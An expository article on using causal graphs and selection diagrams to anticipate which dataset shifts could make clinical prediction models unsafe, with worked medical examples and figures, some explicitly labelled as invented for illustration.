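# Anticipating harmful dataset shifts from a causal graph of how the data arise

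## Background: mechanisms, dataset shift and risk

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of a predictive model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on. Many standard examples come from medicine, where a model that predicts sepsis well at one hospital may do badly at another because the patients, the equipment or the doctors' habits differ. A hospital considering such a model therefore needs to know which local differences could make the model unsafe, and whether anyone can identify them before it is used.

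More testing at the original hospital will not show whether a model is safe under other conditions, because the test patients share that hospital's peculiarities. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a well-known case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model trained on hospitalised patients predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for people with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because the hospital was more likely to send people with asthma directly to intensive care. But the project's purpose was triage, or deciding whom to admit, and patients at that stage have not yet had intensive care, so relying on the model's lower risk estimate for asthma would have been dangerous.

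Someone who knew the admission policy could have predicted this. A causal graph records such knowledge in a form one can calculate with.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

The data-generating process is the chain of real-world steps (biology, behaviour, policy, measurement) that produces the recorded data. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows are its descendants. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities for B. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow because it rules out a direct effect.

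Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, give a small example. A hospital wants to screen for meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously low. Smoking is a risk factor for meningitis. It also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers, and these drugs lower blood pressure too. Leaving heart disease out for brevity, the graph has four arrows:

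- smoking → meningitis
- smoking → beta blockers
- meningitis → blood pressure
- beta blockers → blood pressure

The rule by which a variable arises from its direct causes is its mechanism, written P(V | parents of V). Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution of all the variables:

P(smoking, meningitis, beta blockers, blood pressure) = P(smoking) × P(meningitis | smoking) × P(beta blockers | smoking) × P(blood pressure | meningitis, beta blockers)

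If every variable is a yes or a no, an unrestricted joint distribution takes 15 numbers to specify and this product takes 9. The main benefit, though, is that each factor describes a separate part of the world. A new prescribing guideline changes P(beta blockers | smoking) but not how the drugs act on the body. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explicitly assume this separation: the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. That is plausible for the effects of drugs on the body but less plausible for policies, since a hospital that starts to receive sicker patients may well change its rules in response.

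An environment is one setting, such as a hospital or a time period, with its own version of each mechanism. Two environments can share a causal graph but differ in one or more mechanisms.

### Reading dependence off the graph

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. A graph implies many such independences, which we can find by following the paths between two variables and checking the direction of the arrows at each node in between.

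In a chain, such as smoking → meningitis → blood pressure, the first variable gives information about the last unless the middle one is known. Once a patient's meningitis status is known, her smoking adds no information about her blood pressure along this path, though it may still add some along the path through beta blockers. The same is true of a fork, such as meningitis ← smoking → beta blockers, where the two outer variables are associated unless the middle one is known. People on beta blockers will have meningitis somewhat more often than others, even though the drug does not cause it, but the association along this path disappears when smokers are compared only with other smokers.

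Colliders work the other way round. The path meningitis → blood pressure ← beta blockers carries no information unless the blood pressure is known. If a patient's pressure is known to be very low, learning that she takes beta blockers makes meningitis less likely, because the drug explains part of the drop. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with two independent coins and a report that at least one of them landed tails. Given the report, the first coin is tails with probability 2/3. If we also learn that the second landed heads, the first must be tails. Without the report, the second coin's result would not change the probability that the first is tails.

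The general rule is d-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set in every distribution the graph can generate. If a path stays open, the two variables may be dependent given the set, but they need not be.

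For a predictive model, the known variables are its inputs. Suppose the meningitis model takes blood pressure and beta blockers as inputs, and smoking was not recorded. Two paths then connect beta blockers to meningitis, one through smoking and doctors' prescribing habits, the other through the collider at blood pressure. The model will use both, and its training gives it no way to distinguish them.

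### The running example

From here on, we use a simpler example. A patient either has a disease (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). Doctors order a laboratory test (O = 1) more often for sick patients, and a result L exists only if they order the test. The causal graph has arrows Y → O, Y → L and O → L. We take the rates from a simulation in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), where half the patients are sick and doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick patients. Results centre on 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap heavily and a single result is weak evidence of disease.

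The test order is itself fairly good evidence that a patient is sick. Half of all patients get the test, and 73% of those are sick, so the model can use the order to predict illness before the laboratory runs the test. The order is a non-causal feature, an input that predicts the outcome without causing it.

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that every entry in a health record reflects somebody's decision to collect it, and that these decisions vary with training, policy and insurance incentives. They trained mortality models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on weekend admissions, when test ordering follows a different pattern. Models that ignored the timing and choice of tests predicted worse and also transferred worse. This is one database and one fairly mild shift, but it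 shows that a feature can be worth keeping even though it depends on policy.

### Intervening on a variable

The notation do(O = 1) means making a doctor order a test, as opposed to observing that she ordered one. To compute its effects, one deletes the arrows into O, sets O to 1, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Among patients whose doctors chose to test them, P(Y = 1 | O = 1) = 0.73. If the hospital tests everybody, P(Y = 1 | do(O = 1)) = 0.50, because ordering a test does not change whether a patient is ill. A new testing policy is a milder intervention that keeps the arrow from Y to O but changes the rule for ordering tests.

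This is also why the direction of the factorisation matters. As plain probability, P(Y) × P(O | Y) and P(O) × P(Y | O) are equally correct, and no amount of data on Y and O alone would favour one over the other. Suppose the hospital raises its overall testing rate from 50% to 80%. Someone who used the second form, changed P(O) and held P(Y | O) fixed would calculate that about 64% of patients are now sick (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27), as if more testing had caused more disease. Thams and colleagues make the same point with a factorisation in which a change in testing alters the patients' ages. Their method can still compute a risk for such a shift, but no event in a hospital corresponds to it.

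### Risk

A model's risk is its expected loss in a given distribution. For a model f with inputs X, outcome Y and loss function ℓ,

risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The table shows error rates, **invented for illustration**, for a model in the running example. The shares of patients follow from the testing rates above.

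| Group | Share of all patients | Error rate (invented) | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 0.365 | 0.10 | 0.0365 |
| Healthy, tested | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.0405 |
| Sick, untested | 0.135 | 0.60 | 0.0810 |
| Sick, tested | 0.365 | 0.20 | 0.0730 |
| All patients | 1.000 | | 0.231 |

The table needs one assumption that is easy to miss. A model that knew only O and L could not tell one untested patient from another, so whatever it gained on the healthy untested it would lose on the sick untested, and those two error rates would have to add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.70. So the model must have some other input, say body temperature, which depends on the disease and plays no part in the decision to test. With that in place, the four error rates stay put when the prevalence or the testing policy changes, and only the shares move:

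risk = Σ P(y) × P(o | y) × error(y, o), summed over the four groups.

Testing everybody, for example, gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. The error rate among the patients doctors now choose to test is lower, about 0.227, because a larger share of them are sick, and the tested model does better on sick patients.

A dataset shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than its users can accept. Any other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk. The users must choose this threshold themselves, since it can't be calculated. When the future distribution is unknown, one can instead consider the worst-case risk, which is the highest risk over a stated set of possible distributions.

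### The standard types of shift

Machine learning researchers usually classify dataset shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists four basic types.

| Type | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model built on younger patients meets older ones |
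| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | A new treatment protocol alters outcomes for the same kind of patient |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | The disease is rarer, with the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal features shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | New imaging equipment renders the same disease differently |

A change in testing policy in the running example belongs in the last row. In practice, several parts often change together, and Butler and colleagues judge that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

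The arrows determine which of these conditional distributions is a mechanism, and so may be expected to stay the same when other parts of the system change. If X causes Y, prediction runs in the causal direction, and the mechanism is P(Y | X), which may be expected to stay the same when P(X) changes. Schölkopf and colleagues warn, however, that a model fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training inputs were dense, and the inputs from a new population may lie elsewhere. If Y causes X, prediction is anticausal. The mechanism is then P(X | Y), and by Bayes' rule P(Y | X) changes whenever the prevalence of Y does.

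The causal direction is not always obvious from the task. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that someone digitally edits the image before it is annotated. If the edit could change the annotation, the image causes the annotation. For example, editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. But it could change whether a dermatologist looking at the photograph labels the lesion "suspicious", so predicting that label is causal.

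### One label, several causal stories

The types in the table describe how the probabilities changed, but not why. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common sources of covariate shift. That term may fit a shift to an older population, but whether it fits a change of scanner depends on the arrows in the causal graph. If the task is to reproduce outlines that radiologists draw on the image, P(Y | X) can plausibly stay the same. If the task is to detect a disease that affects how the image looks, the new scanner changes P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) will generally change too, which the definition of covariate shift rules out.

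According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a correction designed for label shift can drastically worsen a model's calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, when the shift is actually a covariate shift. The paper's method distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Its covariate category includes both new scanners and new demographics, so even a correct classification can leave the cause of the shift unknown.

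In the running example, the same drop in testing can accompany a lower or higher model risk, depending on its cause. Suppose the share of patients tested falls from 50% to 36% at two new hospitals. At hospital A the disease is rarer: 20% of patients have it, and doctors test the healthy and the sick at the old rates. At hospital B half the patients are sick, as before, but doctors now test only 45% of them, while still testing 27% of the healthy. Someone who watches only the testing rate may well call both cases covariate shift. The usual correction for that is importance weighting, which reweights the training patients until their inputs resemble those at the new site. Weighting by testing status predicts a risk of about 0.232 at either hospital, almost exactly the original figure, but the actual risk is 0.185 at A and 0.287 at B.

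Butler and colleagues open with a similar hypothetical. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different, and importance weighting barely helps. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

More data of the same sort may not settle which story is true. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, imagine a randomised trial of a treatment X in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where a variable Z has a different distribution. If Z is age, and the treatment works equally well in both cities at any given age, one averages the age-specific effects over New York's ages:

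P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over z,

where the star marks New York. Now let Z be language skill, which tracks age but has no effect on the outcome, and let age be unrecorded. If New Yorkers merely acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result carries over unchanged, and the formula above would spoil it. Any distribution of X, Y and Z that the language graph can produce, the age graph can produce as well. The choice between them has to come from knowledge of how the data arise.

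### Origins

That example belongs to the theory of transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim introduced in 2011 to determine when a causal finding from one population holds in another. For this they developed selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes that mark where two populations may differ. A year later, Schölkopf and colleagues applied the direction of causation to ordinary prediction by distinguishing causal from anticausal learning. The retrospective *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) traces that work to the intuition that causal mechanisms should be invariant, which was hard to apply because many classifiers predict causes from effects. In 2018, Subbaswamy and Saria drew on both lines of work with health models in mind. They called most existing methods reactive because those methods needed data from the new site before they could correct anything. They proposed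 a proactive approach, which uses a graph of the mechanisms to find the relationships that might not carry over and removes them before the model is deployed.

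## Drawing the graph and marking what may change

Before a causal graph can show which changes would harm a model, someone has to draw it and decide which of its mechanisms may change. The natural order is to specify the prediction target and the places where the model will run, list the variables, draw the arrows, and then ask who or what sets each mechanism.

### From a prediction problem to a graph

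Butler and colleagues begin with the target and the intended environments, and they want both clinicians and engineers to help define them. Whether a mechanism counts as unstable depends on which environments are considered. The graph for a model that one hospital builds for itself needs to mark whatever may change there over the next few years, while the graph for a model sold to forty hospitals needs to mark whatever differs among them. In the running example, the target is the disease, and the model will go to hospitals whose testing policies its developers do not know.

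The list of variables should cover everything that helps produce the data, including variables that nobody recorded and some that will never be inputs to the model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) maps a system that predicts which customers will leave a company. The map allows for outside factors such as service quality and the economy, which can change customers' behaviour and so the model's inputs.

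Entry into the dataset is another variable that is easy to forget. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts readmission for heart failure and uses severe asthma as an input. The two conditions are unrelated in the general population, but either can put a person in hospital, so admission is a collider, and using only hospital records conditions on it. At a hospital with strict admission rules, a patient without asthma must have had worse heart failure to be admitted, so the model learns that asthma protects against readmission. The association between asthma and readmission will be different at a community hospital with looser rules.

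Two variables may also share a cause that nobody measured. In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) draw a two-headed arrow between such variables. An analyst can draw this arrow even without being able to name the cause.

We can find the ordinary arrows by asking what the person or machine that produced a value was responding to. A doctor who orders a test responds to symptoms, so Y → O in the running example stands for a longer chain. We can leave out the intermediate variables unless one of them also appears elsewhere in the graph. We assumed earlier that body temperature doesn't affect the decision to test. If doctors do test patients because they are feverish, the graph needs an arrow from temperature to the test order, and the four error rates in the earlier table would change with the policy.

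The last step is to go through the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who or what sets it | Could it differ at another hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y) | Who lives nearby, and who refers them | Yes |
| P(O given Y) | Doctors' habits, guidelines, budgets | Yes |
| P(L given Y, O) | Physiology and laboratory equipment | The equipment could |
| P(temperature given Y) | Physiology and thermometers | Probably not by much |

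A real analysis would mark at least the top two, but we mark only P(O | Y) to see the effect of testing policy by itself.

### Selection diagrams and unstable edges

A selection diagram adds square nodes to the causal graph, each with one arrow into one variable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, define an arrow from a square node S to a variable V to mean that the mechanism generating V may vary arbitrarily between environments. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which is missing from the data, causes cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. The drug works the same way everywhere but prescribing habits differ, so the diagram has one square node, pointing at aspirin. Leaving the other variables without square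 nodes means assuming that their mechanisms are the same at every hospital where the model is meant to be used.

*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) gives a formal rule for two known environments. The diagram has a square node wherever a mechanism differs between the two, and it includes every arrow that exists in either environment's graph. For example, if doctors at the training hospital test everybody on arrival while doctors elsewhere test people who look ill, the arrow Y → O belongs in the diagram, even though the training data contain no trace of it.

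Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria mark arrows instead of variables, which lets an analyst be more specific about what may change. An unstable edge is an arrow whose effect may differ between environments. In the running example, for instance, the laboratory result among tested patients follows the equation L = a + b × Y + noise, with a = −0.5 and b = 1.

- **A change in the mean** alters only a. If a badly calibrated analyser adds 0.3 to every result, healthy patients centre on −0.2 and sick ones on 0.8.
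- **A change in the strength of one edge** alters b. With a less sensitive assay and b = 0.6, healthy patients stay at −0.5 and sick ones drop to 0.1.
- **A change in the whole mechanism** can alter anything about P(L | Y, O), including the amount of noise.

An edge's strength is its natural direct effect, which is the average change in a variable when one parent switches value and the other parents keep the values they had before the switch. In a linear equation, this is the parent's coefficient. If a variable's whole mechanism may change, the analyst marks every edge into that variable. If the variable has no parents, the analyst adds a node to represent the mechanism and marks the edge from that node to the variable.

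Edge marks are most useful for a variable with several parents. In the meningitis example, a hospital might switch to a stronger beta blocker. That would change the drug's effect on blood pressure but not meningitis's effect on it, so a method that can separate the two effects may still learn from blood pressure. Marking the whole mechanism for blood pressure would rule that out.

The marks show where a change may happen but not its size or form, which are worth recording too if known. In Butler and colleagues' example of brain-wave recordings, the reference voltage drifts and adds a similar amount to all readings from nearby regions. Because the form of this change is known, standard preprocessing can cancel it.

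### A checklist of sources

Butler and colleagues sort the sources of change in healthcare into three categories, which they offer as prompts rather than a complete or tidy classification.

Population changes are changes in patients' ages, incomes and other illnesses, and in who manages to get a referral. If family doctors start to use a model built on hospital admissions, they will apply it to people at an earlier stage of disease. Most of these changes are marked on a variable near the top of the graph, such as age or prevalence.

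Exposure, selection and observation changes concern how institutions treat, admit and measure people. A model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic may later receive self-reported figures. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness, can depend on who assigns them. In oncology, more sensitive diagnostic tools have changed the disease stage assigned to patients whose health had not changed. To mark a change in measurement, the graph needs separate nodes for the real quantity and the recorded one, with the square node pointing to the recorded one.

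Definition changes alter what the data mean. The official criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. With changes like these, the variable marked in the graph is often the outcome, and Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that no choice of input features then gives a stable prediction.

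### Ink on skin and a dementia drug

In one of Butler and colleagues' cases, a model predicts from photographs of skin lesions whether a biopsy will find cancer. The hidden disease state determines both the biopsy result and the skin's appearance, which the photograph captures. Clinicians often draw on the skin around areas that worry them, and the ink shows up in the picture. The graph therefore has a second path from appearance to image, through the markings. Doctors and clinics differ in how freely they mark the skin, so the environment node points to the markings.

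In an invented example, 20% of lesions are malignant, and doctors at the training clinic mark 60% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. Then 60% of marked lesions are malignant, so ink helps the model predict malignancy. At a second clinic, doctors mark 60% of all lesions, whether malignant or benign, so only 20% of marked lesions are malignant and the ink carries no information. The lesions look the same at both clinics. Butler and colleagues suggest editing the ink out of the training images, or training on several clinics with different marking habits so that the model learns not to rely on it. They also warn that clinics may differ in whom they refer or biopsy, which would link the environment to the biopsy result and give the model another shortcut.

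The other case is a model that predicts severe dementia two years ahead. Its inputs are a blood biomarker and whether the patient has a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Hidden neurodegeneration affects the biomarker, the prescription and the dementia. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early and others only once symptoms are advanced, so the square node points at the prescription.

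Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of patients with a positive biomarker have advanced degeneration. Half of those will develop severe dementia within two years, against 10% of the rest. A conservative clinic prescribes to half of the advanced patients and nobody else, so a patient with a prescription there has a 50% chance of severe dementia. At a clinic that prescribes to 90% of patients in both groups, the chance is 34%, which a model trained at the conservative clinic would greatly overstate. Given the biomarker alone, the chance is 34% at both clinics. Butler and colleagues would drop the prescription from the model unless a stress test shows that keeping it does little damage or data from the new clinic allow a correction.

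### Evidence for a mark

A written policy is the most direct evidence that a mechanism may change, because it describes the mechanism and is dated. Butler and colleagues mention a lung cancer screening rule that covers people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked. If the rule is widened, doctors will find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight, and a model that relies on weight loss may become less accurate. But much of medical practice is unwritten. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria cite a study of three-year mortality in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted death better than its result did. Hospital policy explains some of that timing, and individual doctors' preferences explain the rest.

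Interviews can fill the gap. For *Central venous catheter infections*, a study to inform future clinical trials, researchers drafted a graph from the literature, interviewed clinicians in Australia, Japan and France for about 45 minutes each, and then held a workshop on the results. *Building causal models in pain research* describes drawing one graph each from the literature, from researchers and from people who live with chronic pain, then reconciling the three. Both projects aimed to work out which arrows to draw, but interviews across several countries could also show where practice differs.

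Few published graphs come with this much support. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reviewed 72 of them and found no stated justification for the arrows in 50, and mention of expert involvement in only 11. Experts may also disagree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that five specialists who drew graphs of Alzheimer's disease differed so much that the consensus version kept any arrow two of them had drawn.

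Past differences between sites are also evidence of what may change. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, pool data from several sites, add the site as a variable, and run a structure learning algorithm, which infers a graph from the conditional independences in the data. They require that nothing in the graph cause the site. Any variable that the site might directly affect is then a candidate for a mark. However, this method finds only changes that have already happened. If the training hospitals used different X-ray machines but the same departmental protocols, the data would reveal that the machines vary but not that the protocols could. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes more generally that a relationship which held at every past site may fail at a new one, and that even infinite data from the past sites would not rule this out.

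### How well language models draw graphs

Since experts' time is expensive, several groups have tested whether language models can replace them. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, compared three language models with three structure learning algorithms on 26 published networks of 8 to 70 variables. The language models together found 60% of the true arrows and pointed 96% of those the right way. The algorithms, working from 10,000 records per dataset, found 80% but pointed only 77% of those the right way. Averaging the two sources gave an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 means a graph has all the true arrows and no false ones. The algorithms alone scored 0.66 and the language models alone 0.57. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) similarly reports that a language model answered 93.3% of questions about direction correctly, but only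 66.4% of questions about whether an arrow exists.

These figures may be too high because Kitson and Constantinou generated their records from the true graphs, with no hidden causes or missing values, so the algorithms probably scored better than they would on real data. The figures may also be too low, because the language models were small, cheap ones from 2025, well behind the best of late 2026. Memorisation could also have raised the scores, though Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variable names and found no sign that it explained their gains. Srivastava and colleagues showed that older models could reproduce some standard test graphs almost perfectly. On the Alzheimer's graph, which experts had published after the models' training data ended, the best language-model method scored 0.56, and on a COVID-19 graph with 63 variables it scored 0.05. Adding data raised the Alzheimer's score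 to 0.73 but hardly improved the COVID-19 score.

The size of the graph seems to be an obstacle. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) notes that a single prompt to a language model has produced accurate graphs only in well-understood settings with up to five variables. Its method uses five steps to draw a graph for each patient, averaging 14 variables, and displays the graph beside the patient's record so that people can check it.

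All these tests score language models only on arrows, not on whether they can tell which mechanisms vary from one hospital to another. An analyst who asks a model to mark those mechanisms therefore has no comparable accuracy figure.

### How one arrow changes the verdict

The dementia graph has no arrow from the prescription to later severity, but donepezil treats symptoms, and doctors judge severity partly by symptoms. Suppose the drug cuts a patient's chance of a "severe" rating by a fifth and the other invented numbers stay the same. The table gives the chance of severe dementia for a patient with a positive biomarker.

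| | Conservative clinic | Early-prescribing clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrow from drug to severity** | | |
| Biomarker alone | 34% | 34% |
| Biomarker and a prescription | 50% | 34% |
| **Arrow from drug to severity** | | |
| Biomarker alone | 31% | 28% |
| Biomarker and a prescription | 40% | 27% |

Dropping the prescription gives a stable predictor if the graph does not include the arrow. Adding the arrow makes both predictors unstable. The policy now affects the outcome, so the relationship between the biomarker and the outcome changes with the policy, and the prescription still indicates how advanced the disease is in a way that depends on the clinic. The numbers show that the biomarker model is still much steadier than the other, which could not be determined from the graph alone.

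A reversed arrow can be just as misleading. Drawing O → Y in the running example repeats the earlier mistake of assuming that P(Y | O) stays fixed when the testing policy changes, but the share of tested patients who are sick falls from 0.73 to 0.625 at hospital B.

Leaving out a hidden cause has a similar effect. Without smoking, the lung cancer graph is cancer → chest pain ← aspirin, and a change in prescribing seems not to harm a model that uses both inputs. The data may expose this mistake, because the graph implies that cancer is equally common among people who take aspirin and people who don't. Software can check a graph's implied independences automatically. However, *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) cautions against judging a graph by the number of failed checks, since no general-purpose test of conditional independence has a known false-alarm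 rate for every kind of data. A graph can also pass when it shouldn't, as this one would at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking.

The hardest error to catch is a change that nobody listed. If it has not happened yet, the training data cannot reveal it.

### Working with a doubtful graph

One reply is to keep every graph that fits the data and accept only conclusions that hold in all of them. Subbaswamy and Saria do this with a partial graph, in which some arrowheads remain undecided. The analyst marks the variables whose mechanisms may change, and the method accepts a predictor only if it is stable in every complete graph that the partial one allows. This protects against getting an arrow's direction wrong when the data do not determine it. It protects less against an arrow that is missing from the training sites, because the method assumes that every independence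 in the data reflects the structure of the graph.

The same approach works when the arrows are known but the marks are uncertain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a skin cancer model whose inputs are two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. Patients at the new site have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other group changes too. A predictor that uses only the causes is stable either way, while one that adds the doubtful symptoms may be more accurate or may fail. They keep both candidates and choose between them using a few labelled cases from the new site. For linear regression, they prove that the number of cases needed scales inversely with the gap in risk between the candidates, so halving the gap roughly doubles the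 number. With fewer cases, no algorithm can choose reliably, however much data the original site has.

If there is no new data, it is safer to draw too many arrows and square nodes than too few. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) explains that extra ones make conclusions vaguer but not false. Suppose half of patients receive a treatment and 80% of those recover. If no hidden cause affects both treatment and recovery, treating everyone would give 80% recovery. A graph that allows for such a cause supports only the conclusion that recovery would be between 40% and 90%, which still includes the right answer. The 40% of arrows that language models miss are therefore more worrying than the false ones they add. However, an analyst who marks every mechanism as changeable will find no stable predictor.

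Butler and colleagues doubt that a graph can represent every important change. They point to workflows, policy targets, the allocation of resources and professional norms, which may affect a model's performance as much as a scanner does and may be hard to model formally. A selection diagram can represent a testing policy, but it has difficulty with a change that affects many mechanisms at once or creates a new arrow, for example when nurses come to trust a model's alerts and order tests because of them. The model's output then affects its own future data. Because all the environments in a selection diagram share one set of arrows, the diagram covers this change only if someone drew that arrow beforehand. Butler and colleagues therefore want people to study how the hospital works in practice, in addition to doing the causal modelling.

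## Testing on the graph whether a predictor is exposed

We can check a proposed set of inputs before fitting a model by tracing paths in a marked graph. A predictor is exposed if the relation it relies on can change when an unstable mechanism changes.

### The criterion

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria call a path unstable if it contains at least one unstable edge. A path is active, or open, if the known variables do not block it. Their theorem concerns P(Y | Z), the probability of the outcome Y given a set of inputs Z. This distribution is stable if

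- no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge, and
- the mechanism that generates Y is itself stable.

Stable means that P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment that shares the graph, however much the unstable mechanisms differ.

The proof uses selection diagrams again. For each unstable edge, it adds a square node, representing the choice of hospital, that points at the variable the edge enters. If the square node is independent of Y given the inputs, learning which hospital a patient is in would not change the prediction, so the prediction must be the same at every hospital. A square node pointing at a variable V can be connected to Y in two ways. V may be Y itself or one of its causes, so that the change affects Y unless an input blocks the path. Or V may be a collider, with one arrow from the square node and another on a path from Y. That path opens only if V or one of its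 descendants is an input, and then what we can infer about Y from V depends on the hospital.

Running the test from the square nodes is safer than running it from the inputs. Read literally, the theorem covers only paths that start at an input, so a model with no inputs would pass whenever Y's own mechanism is stable. But if age causes a disease and the new site has older patients, a model that always predicts the old average will be wrong because the disease is more common there. Testing from the square nodes detects this problem by finding the path from the square node through age to the disease.

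Subbaswamy and Saria treat selection into the dataset as a known variable, so any path with a collider there is open, as with asthma in the heart failure model.

### Applying it to the running example

In the running example (Y → O → L, Y → L and disease → temperature), we marked only the testing policy, so the unstable edge is Y → O. We can now test different sets of inputs.

- **Temperature alone.** The only open path is the arrow from disease to temperature, which is stable. The square node meets the disease at the test order, a collider that the model does not use. The predictor passes.
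- **The test order.** The arrow that connects it to the disease is the unstable edge, so the predictor fails.
- **The laboratory result without the test order.** The path L ← O ← Y is open and contains the unstable edge. The predictor fails.
- **All three.** The edge between disease and test order is still open, since no other input can block a direct arrow. The predictor fails.

The third case can arise in practice when a developer who is worried about testing policy deletes the column of test orders but keeps the column of results. A blank result still shows that nobody ordered the test, so the model has the same information as before and remains exposed.

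Even for a given test result, the chance of disease depends on the testing policy. A result of exactly 0 is equally likely in sick and healthy patients, so it is no evidence either way. A patient with that result therefore has the same chance of disease as tested patients in general, which is 73% at the training hospital, 62.5% at hospital B, where doctors test fewer of the sick, and 50% at a hospital that tests everybody. A result of 1 multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7, which raises the chances at these hospitals to 88%, 82% and 73%.

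### Exposure is not a measure of harm

The graphical test shows whether a relation can change, but not how far it will change or how much harm the change will do. Suppose a new hospital tests 72% of its sick patients instead of 73%. The chance that a tested patient is sick falls from 0.730 to 0.727, a drop too small for a doctor to notice, but the test order still fails the criterion, just as it would if the hospital had reversed its policy.

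The change may even lower the model's error rate. With the invented error rates from the background section, the model is wrong for 23.1% of patients at the training hospital. If doctors at another hospital test 95% of the sick and still 27% of the healthy, its error rate falls to 18.7%, because it makes fewer errors on sick patients who have had the test than on those who have not.

A predictor that passes the test is not necessarily good, either. Thams and colleagues discuss a version of this example in which age is also an input. A model that uses only age has the same risk under every testing policy, but they consider it overly conservative if the policy can change only a little.

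### Dropping an input or recording another

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria sort stable predictors into three levels by what one must do to the graph to get rid of the unstable edge. Level 1 consists of ordinary conditional distributions, P(Y | Z), where the developer chooses only which variables to include in Z.

In the lung cancer example, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria predict cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K) is missing from the data, and K → A is the unstable edge because prescribing habits vary.

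A model that uses aspirin and chest pain fails, because the path aspirin ← smoking → cancer is open. Removing aspirin from the model does not help, because this opens the path chest pain ← aspirin ← smoking → cancer, which contains the same edge. The only stable choice is to use no inputs and give every patient the average risk.

Suppose half of patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Among people taking aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 8% of those without it have chest pain. Both figures double among people not taking aspirin. At the first hospital, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin. At the second, the two rates are swapped. The table shows the chance of cancer for different kinds of patient.

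| What the model knows about the patient | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Has chest pain | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Has chest pain, takes aspirin | 46.5% | 21.5% |
| Has chest pain, takes aspirin, smokes | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Has chest pain, takes aspirin, does not smoke | 9.3% | 9.3% |

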